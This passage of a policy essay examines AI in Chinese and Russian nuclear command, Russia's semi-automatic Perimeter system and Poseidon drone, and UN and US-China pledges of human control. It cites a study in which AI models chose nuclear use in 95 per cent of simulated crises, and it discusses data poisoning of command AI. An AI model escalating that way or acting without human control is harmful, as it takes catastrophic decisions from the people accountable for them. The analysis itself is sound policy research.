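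In 2019 Saalman found little or no discussion in Chinese technical writing of keeping people involved in decisions. Such discussion has since appeared, at least outside the engineering literature. In 2021 an expert in *PLA Daily* warned against automated retaliation, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, wrote in 2024 that keeping nuclear forces at higher readiness would make false alarms more likely. SIPRI's 2026 survey finds Chinese expert papers that refer to human control over nuclear decisions, and Xi Jinping has endorsed the principle.

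The engineers still mostly look for technical solutions. Richter and Tom found studies on suppressing false alarms in infrared satellites, but few proposals for political rules that might slow a response. They also report that in 2025 a Chinese military university publication praised a Rocket Force research official for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Richter and Tom still consider automated retaliation unlikely. A more realistic danger is that Chinese leaders would keep the final decision but have to make it quickly, based on a single merged assessment they could not check.

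### Russian command and the "Dead Hand"

Russian military writers have been enthusiastic about AI, but they mostly describe battlefield uses. Vasily Kashin, a Russian contributor to Saalman's volume, cites a 2018 article by Burenok and two colleagues on the military uses they expected soonest. These included modelling tactical situations, linking command with reconnaissance, guarding valuable sites and training troops, but not deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

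The systems that Kashin describes fit this pattern. Akatsiya-M, a mobile command system for the army, checks whether units have carried out orders and analyses chemical and biological threats. Bylina is an electronic warfare system that its manufacturer says can operate by itself under an operator's supervision. Nerekhta, a small armed robot that protects missile sites from saboteurs, has the clearest connection to nuclear weapons. It guarded a Topol-M missile during an exercise near Irkutsk in 2016. A malfunction could have serious results, but the robot has no part in ordering a launch. These examples don't show that Russia has put machine learning into its missile warning or nuclear command.

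Russia has a Cold War system, Perimeter, that automates part of retaliation. Many Western writers call it the "Dead Hand", and it was a precaution against an attack that killed the Soviet leadership. Li Xiang writes in Saalman's volume that Perimeter would launch nuclear missiles automatically if its seismic, light, radiation and pressure sensors detected a nuclear attack.

Most accounts disagree with Li about the human role in a launch. According to Horowitz, if Perimeter detected an attack, it would first try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. On this account, the system determines whether the conditions for retaliation exist and passes on the order, but people remain in the chain below it. Horowitz adds that specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether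 the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in a newspaper interview that it existed and was operational.

Perimeter might make a rushed launch less likely, because a leader who believes that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But Perimeter's sensors could be wrong, and local officers who received an order from it during a crisis would have few ways to check whether the order was justified.

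### Poseidon and China's unmanned craft

Russia has gone further than China in openly giving an unmanned craft a nuclear mission. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, or very large torpedo, about 24 metres long. In Saalman's volume, Hwang Il-Soon and Kim Ji-Sun of South Korea cite reports that it can travel 10,000 kilometres at up to 185 kilometres an hour, and that a submarine could carry six. Recent reports put its warhead at up to 2 megatons, while earlier ones claimed 100 megatons.

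Kashin describes Poseidon's purpose as strengthening Russia's second strike, and its speed supports that view. At 185 kilometres an hour, it would need 54 hours to cover 10,000 kilometres. That is too slow to destroy missiles before they leave their silos, but fast enough to retaliate against a port or naval base, and missile defences could not stop it. In October 2025 President Putin said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its reactor. Horowitz, writing in spring 2026, notes that people still dispute whether the system exists and how close it is to deployment.

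Hwang and Kim want a ban, mainly because the reactor would explode with the warhead at the target. They estimate that a small reactor releases about as much energy in a year as a 300-kiloton warhead and would leave radioactive material that lasts about a thousand times longer than a warhead's. They also point out that nobody can inspect or repair an unmanned reactor at sea, so ordinary wear could cause an accident in peacetime. Arie expects Poseidon to provoke countermeasures and perhaps similar weapons. In the same volume, Jiang Tianjiao warns more generally that autonomous underwater vehicles increase the risk of accidental launch and nuclear war.

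The seriousness of the control problem depends on how Russia would use Poseidon. If a submarine released it only after a nuclear attack, people would already have decided to use it, and the drone would need autonomy mostly for navigation. Horowitz mentions that Russia could instead leave it near an enemy coast for years. It would then be an armed nuclear weapon with no crew and poor communications, so a mistaken order or a fault might be impossible to correct.

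China has said much less about what its unmanned craft will carry. Saalman cites reports that it is developing extra-large underwater vehicles, and finds that Chinese texts describe many possible missions for unmanned craft, from surveillance to attack. China is similarly vague about the payload of its DF-ZF hypersonic glider. Saalman acknowledges that vagueness may make an opponent more cautious. It also extends entanglement to new places, because an American captain who meets a large Chinese underwater drone may have to guess whether sinking it would destroy a sensor or a nuclear weapon.

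### Does confidence prevent dangerous automation?

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of them, so a state will accept unreliable automation only if it fears that it could not otherwise retaliate. He thinks vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be most tempted.

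Russia is a difficult case for this argument because its officials express confidence in its deterrent, yet it has shown more interest in unmanned nuclear weapons than the United States has. Horowitz attributes this to Russia feeling weaker in conventional forces and so relying more on nuclear ones. Perimeter suggests another reason, the fear of losing the people who could order a nuclear strike. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it built the system, so it can hardly have feared losing them all. Poseidon is a response to a different fear, that missile defences will stop the warheads Russia launches. A country can be confident about one part of retaliation and automate another, so its overall confidence is a poor guide to what it will build.

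This version of the theory predicts that Russia will be more interested in backup command systems and in weapons that avoid missile defences than in software that decides whether an attack is real. The public evidence fits this prediction, though Russia would probably keep any such software secret.

Horowitz discusses China only briefly, when arguing that authoritarian governments may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers they do not trust. That may hold for drones, but it is less convincing for nuclear weapons, since a leader who distrusts officers has little reason to trust a machine with the same power.

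China's smaller force and its fear of missing a real attack suggest that it should be more tempted than Russia to automate warning. Its research on merging sensor data fits that prediction, and its experts' optimism about AI fits Horowitz's view that people trust a new technology too much in its early years. Horowitz's theory also implies that the temptation should fade as China's arsenal grows, but so far China has expanded its arsenal and its early-warning system together. This may be because China keeps missiles in silos, and if its leaders doubt that those missiles would survive an attack, they have a reason to fire them before anyone has confirmed the alarm. More submarines and mobile launchers would let China wait out an uncertain alarm.

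## What the two governments have said and what limits are proposed

Chinese and Russian officials rarely describe the dangers of AI in as much detail as their experts do. They mostly complain about American policy, and AI is a small part of that complaint. The two governments differ on the use of AI in their own nuclear command. China has joined the United States in a one-sentence commitment to human control, while Russia argues that states should first agree on what "human control" means.

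### China's official line

In 2021 the Chinese government published a position paper on regulating military AI. It warned that AI could worsen strategic miscalculation, weaken trust between states, escalate conflicts and upset the strategic balance, as Lonergan recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Most of these dangers come from states misjudging each other rather than from missiles becoming easier to find.

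By November 2025 the Chinese government was more specific about whom it blamed. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the State Council Information Office accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" by building up weapons and alliances. When it describes threats to strategic stability, the office lists AI in the same sentence as missile defence, outer space and cyberspace, and says all four are changing the balance between offence and defence.

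Jiang Tianjiao is an associate professor at Fudan University who takes part in unofficial talks with American experts. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025), he notes that the white paper is the first with a chapter on governing outer space, cyberspace and AI. He writes that Beijing thinks the unilateralism of particular countries, rather than the technologies themselves, makes the world less secure.

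If American intentions are the problem, restrictions on software will not solve it, and China has little reason to accept any that the United States proposes. The Chinese government follows this logic in its white paper, arguing that no measure for reducing nuclear risks suits every state, that transparency should be voluntary, and that openness about intentions matters most at present. It calls its no-first-use policy "the most practical measure of transparency". An American planner would reply that intentions can change quickly and that the policy reveals nothing about how China's warning software works.

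China sometimes shares facts as well as intentions. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of ballistic missile launches, and in September 2024 it told some countries in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Notice of a launch is useful partly because other countries can see whether it was true, but they cannot check a description of software in the same way.

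### What the 2024 statement covers

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". This rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Read strictly, the statement covers only the decision and leaves both countries free to use AI in the steps before and after it.

Two months earlier, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul made a broader promise of human control and involvement in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it (GZERO Media, 2024). The United States, Britain and France used similar wording in a joint statement to the UN, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (France, *Explanation of vote after the vote*, 2025). Warning and advice inform such a decision, and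 sending launch crews the order is part of executing it.

The broadest wording is in a resolution of December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. On a plain reading, the three texts apply to different uses of AI as follows:

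| What the software does | US–China statement | American, British and French pledge | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches nuclear weapons without a human decision | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Merges warning data into one assessment | Not covered | People must be involved | People must keep control |
| Suggests targets or responses to leaders | Not covered | People must be involved | People must keep control |
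| Passes a leader's order to launch crews | Not covered | People must be involved | People must keep control |
| Attacks another state's nuclear command by cyber means | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2024 statement was probably kept narrow on purpose. In a comparison reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, the researcher Alice Saltini finds that China, Russia and the United States all emphasise AI's role in supporting command decisions. Biden and Xi could easily give up automated launch, which neither government was known to want, but giving up decision support would have been a sacrifice for both.

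None of the three texts would stop the United States from using AI to search for Chinese or Russian missile launchers. They mainly regulate what a state does with its own nuclear command, whereas Chinese and Russian experts mostly fear US action against their countries' nuclear command.

### Russia's official line

Russian officials concentrate on American missile defence. They set out their complaint at length in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which the two governments issued in Moscow on 8 May and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The governments accuse other nuclear powers, clearly meaning the United States above all, of preparing to strike first with precise conventional weapons, alone or combined with nuclear ones. Missile defences would then stop what they call "a radically weakened retaliatory strike".

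This is the combination of search, strike and interception that Li Xiang fears, with AI left out. The two governments also object that Golden Dome ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons and encourages new ways of disabling missiles before launch. They discuss AI only in one short paragraph near the end, where they call for more cooperation on its military uses.

This brevity has at least two possible explanations. Missile defences and precision weapons may already worry both governments enough without AI. The governments may also prefer not to condemn a technology their own armed forces want.

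In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* (2023), Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto compared how Americans and Russians talk about AI and argued that its effect on stability depends on how states perceive it, as well as on what the technology can do. If they are right, Russia's habit of treating AI as part of a larger American threat itself affects stability. Russian officials who expect the United States to use every new tool for a disarming strike may read an ordinary improvement in American satellite analysis as preparation for one.

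Russia and China say in their joint statement that they want to work on new rules for military AI mainly through a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to produce rules for nuclear command, and Russia could block any rule it disliked.

On the same day, Xi and Putin signed a broader statement supporting a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025). Seven months later, Russia voted against General Assembly resolutions on AI in nuclear command, military AI in general and lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that the United States also voted against all three.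 China abstained on the nuclear command and autonomous weapons resolutions and did not oppose the one on military AI in general.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution on nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution is not legally binding. It demands human control and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

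The Russian delegate had given his government's reasons in October, at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from the rest of strategic stability, and that the discussion should be mainly among countries with nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature because states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, which he said would let each government interpret its commitments as it liked.

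This argument is convenient for a government that wants no commitments, but the difficulty it raises is real. If Perimeter passed launch authority to local commanders, as Horowitz describes, governments could disagree about whether that counts as human control, because officers would carry out the launch but no national leader would have decided on it.

Other states saw the same problem as Russia. India's delegate said at the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that humans would make India's nuclear decisions, but that states did not yet have a common understanding of the relevant concepts. Switzerland voted for the text but regretted that it neglected the particular features of human control of nuclear weapons.

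India and Switzerland each stated a position that other countries can hold them to. The General Assembly resolution notes the Chinese and American affirmation of 2024 and a British and French one, but it mentions no pledge from Russia, the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that is left out. The omission means that Russia has given other governments less to hold it to, though it does not show that Russia intends to let machines launch its weapons.

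The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Their objection had some basis, since the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament and reducing nuclear risk but not better early warning. Australia also wanted a more balanced text, but it voted for the resolution.

American policy became more hostile to any international rules. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Russia and the United States voted the same way, but Russia wanted the nuclear powers to settle definitions first, while the United States distrusted the whole process.

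China's reasons are harder to establish. Analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report that they were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Abstaining allowed Beijing to avoid voting against a principle that Xi had endorsed or supporting a call to publish policies that China prefers to disclose only as it chooses.

### Jiang's proposals

Jiang goes well beyond his government's position. He makes eight recommendations to China and the United States, starting with a request that their leaders reaffirm human control and resume talks on strategic stability. Officials would compare definitions of human control and identify situations in which they might lose it. He says the aim is to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control.

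Jiang's version differs from the idea behind the UN debate, in which Australia's delegate spoke of human judgement and conscience. It suits China's highly centralised command, and by his standard an officer who launched on Perimeter's authority would be nearly as worrying as a machine. Few governments would object to repeating the 2024 sentence, but they would object to a precise definition, because explaining how people control a warning system means revealing how it works. Even with a precise definition, verification would be weak, because inspectors who watched an exercise could not be sure that the same software would run in a war.

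His proposal on cyberattack comes closer to the main Chinese fear. He wants both countries to explore a promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command, including by data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from). Neither side could verify that the other was staying out of its networks. If China found a hidden program in a command post, it might not be able to tell who put it there or whether it was meant to spy on the post or disable it.

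American planners would probably resist the promise because it would restrict attempts to defeat missiles before launch. Jiang acknowledges that nuclear command networks may include civilian and dual-use parts, and wants both sides to work out how to avoid attacking parts where an attack could cause misunderstandings. The Chinese armed forces could also object to the promise, because protecting such a network might require China to tell the United States which parts matter most to its nuclear forces. The United States would then have a list of targets if the promise failed.

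Jiang also proposes a staged ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first agree not to deploy any in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other countries about a worldwide ban and eventually a treaty. Negotiators would need to define "unmanned platform" carefully, because every ballistic missile is unmanned after launch.

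This ban would be easier to verify than a rule about software, since satellites can photograph large drones in port and inspectors could check them for warheads. Verification would be much harder at sea. Russia would be the most likely to object because of Poseidon, but Jiang's first stage would not involve Russia. The ban might still be worth having, because it would remove one source of doubt where Chinese and American forces are most likely to meet.

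No first use is the most ambitious of the proposed limits. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts think it could greatly simplify nuclear command and relieve time pressure. A leader who is prepared to retaliate after an attack has landed can wait to see whether an alarm is real, and has less need for faster software.

Jiang says the argument depends on a country's second-strike capability remaining reliable, and Chinese experts fear AI will undermine that reliability. Even if China believed an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, the fear would remain, because the United States could still attack China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. China could make its own no-first-use promise more convincing by keeping most warheads apart from their missiles, although loading missiles into silos makes it less convincing.

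The United States would object that its allies in Europe and Asia rely on its freedom to use nuclear weapons first. Russia would object too, because its 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks.

Jiang's most practical suggestion may be that each country review the safety of its own nuclear systems, test AI thoroughly, build parallel systems so that one fault cannot cause disaster, and install ways of switching AI off. These steps don't require the countries to trust each other, because each has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), also calls for technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. He considers the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because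 states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to account.

Jiang accepts that his measures fall far short of verifiable assurances, but thinks doing nothing would be worse. He cites a King's College London study in which advanced AI models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This finding is a good reason to keep such models from advising leaders on escalation, but it is much less relevant to software that reads radar signals, which is closer to what Chinese engineers are building.

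### The diplomacy of 2026

Formal nuclear arms control weakened further in 2026. Before New START expired in February, Russia offered to keep to its central limits. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea", but the offer was still unanswered by mid-October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN First Committee Gathers as New START Expiry Looms* (2025). The NPT review conference later in 2026 also failed. An American delegate told the UN in November 2025 that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control, while China and Russia say that American military policy obstructs it.

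Washington and Beijing held separate talks on AI. Before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, US officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed the proposal with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York.

Lonergan compares what the Chinese and American governments published after Xi met Trump. In the Chinese account, the two governments continue their dialogue on AI, jointly prevent its misuse, and affirm that "AI must be kept under human control". This is broader than the 2024 sentence but vaguer, because it does not mention nuclear weapons. The American account is more concrete about procedure, announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November 2026.

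Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. They do not limit what either country builds and include no means of verification, so they do not address China's main fear. They could still help with an accident.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang, who belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, described such accidents earlier that month. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their recommendations. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A dedicated military hotline would let a government explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

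Either side can easily test a hotline by calling it, but it is harder to know whether anyone would answer in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. An exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over by then. The new channel would be more useful if Chinese leaders authorised duty officers in advance to confirm a few basic facts.

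Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang likewise proposed a red line against AI attacking nuclear command autonomously. This red line is more modest than his proposed promise not to attack the AI in nuclear command systems at all, because a general could still order an attack. American officials would therefore find it easier to accept. It would reduce the danger of a war that nobody ordered, but would not protect China from a deliberate attempt to disable its missiles.

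Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, took a broadly similar position in June 2026, when he told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should remain under human control. But China also insists that AI safety should not become an excuse for technological barriers, so it may link progress on safety to its complaints about American technology restrictions.

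Russia is not part of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, the incident channel or the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Jiang suggests that China and the United States approach Pakistan, India and perhaps North Korea and Israel about AI, but he does not name Russia. Starting with bilateral talks is understandable, because three-way talks would bring in the war in Ukraine and the dispute over New START. But bilateral talks leave out Russia, which has the largest nuclear stockpile, a semi-automatic system for retaliation and an unmanned nuclear weapon.

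Russia could join an agreement on human control through the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. China has led the five in compiling two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms. Adding an agreed entry on "human control" would meet Russia's demands that the nuclear powers talk among themselves and define their terms first. If Russia still refused to agree, its objection to the UN resolution would look much more like an excuse.
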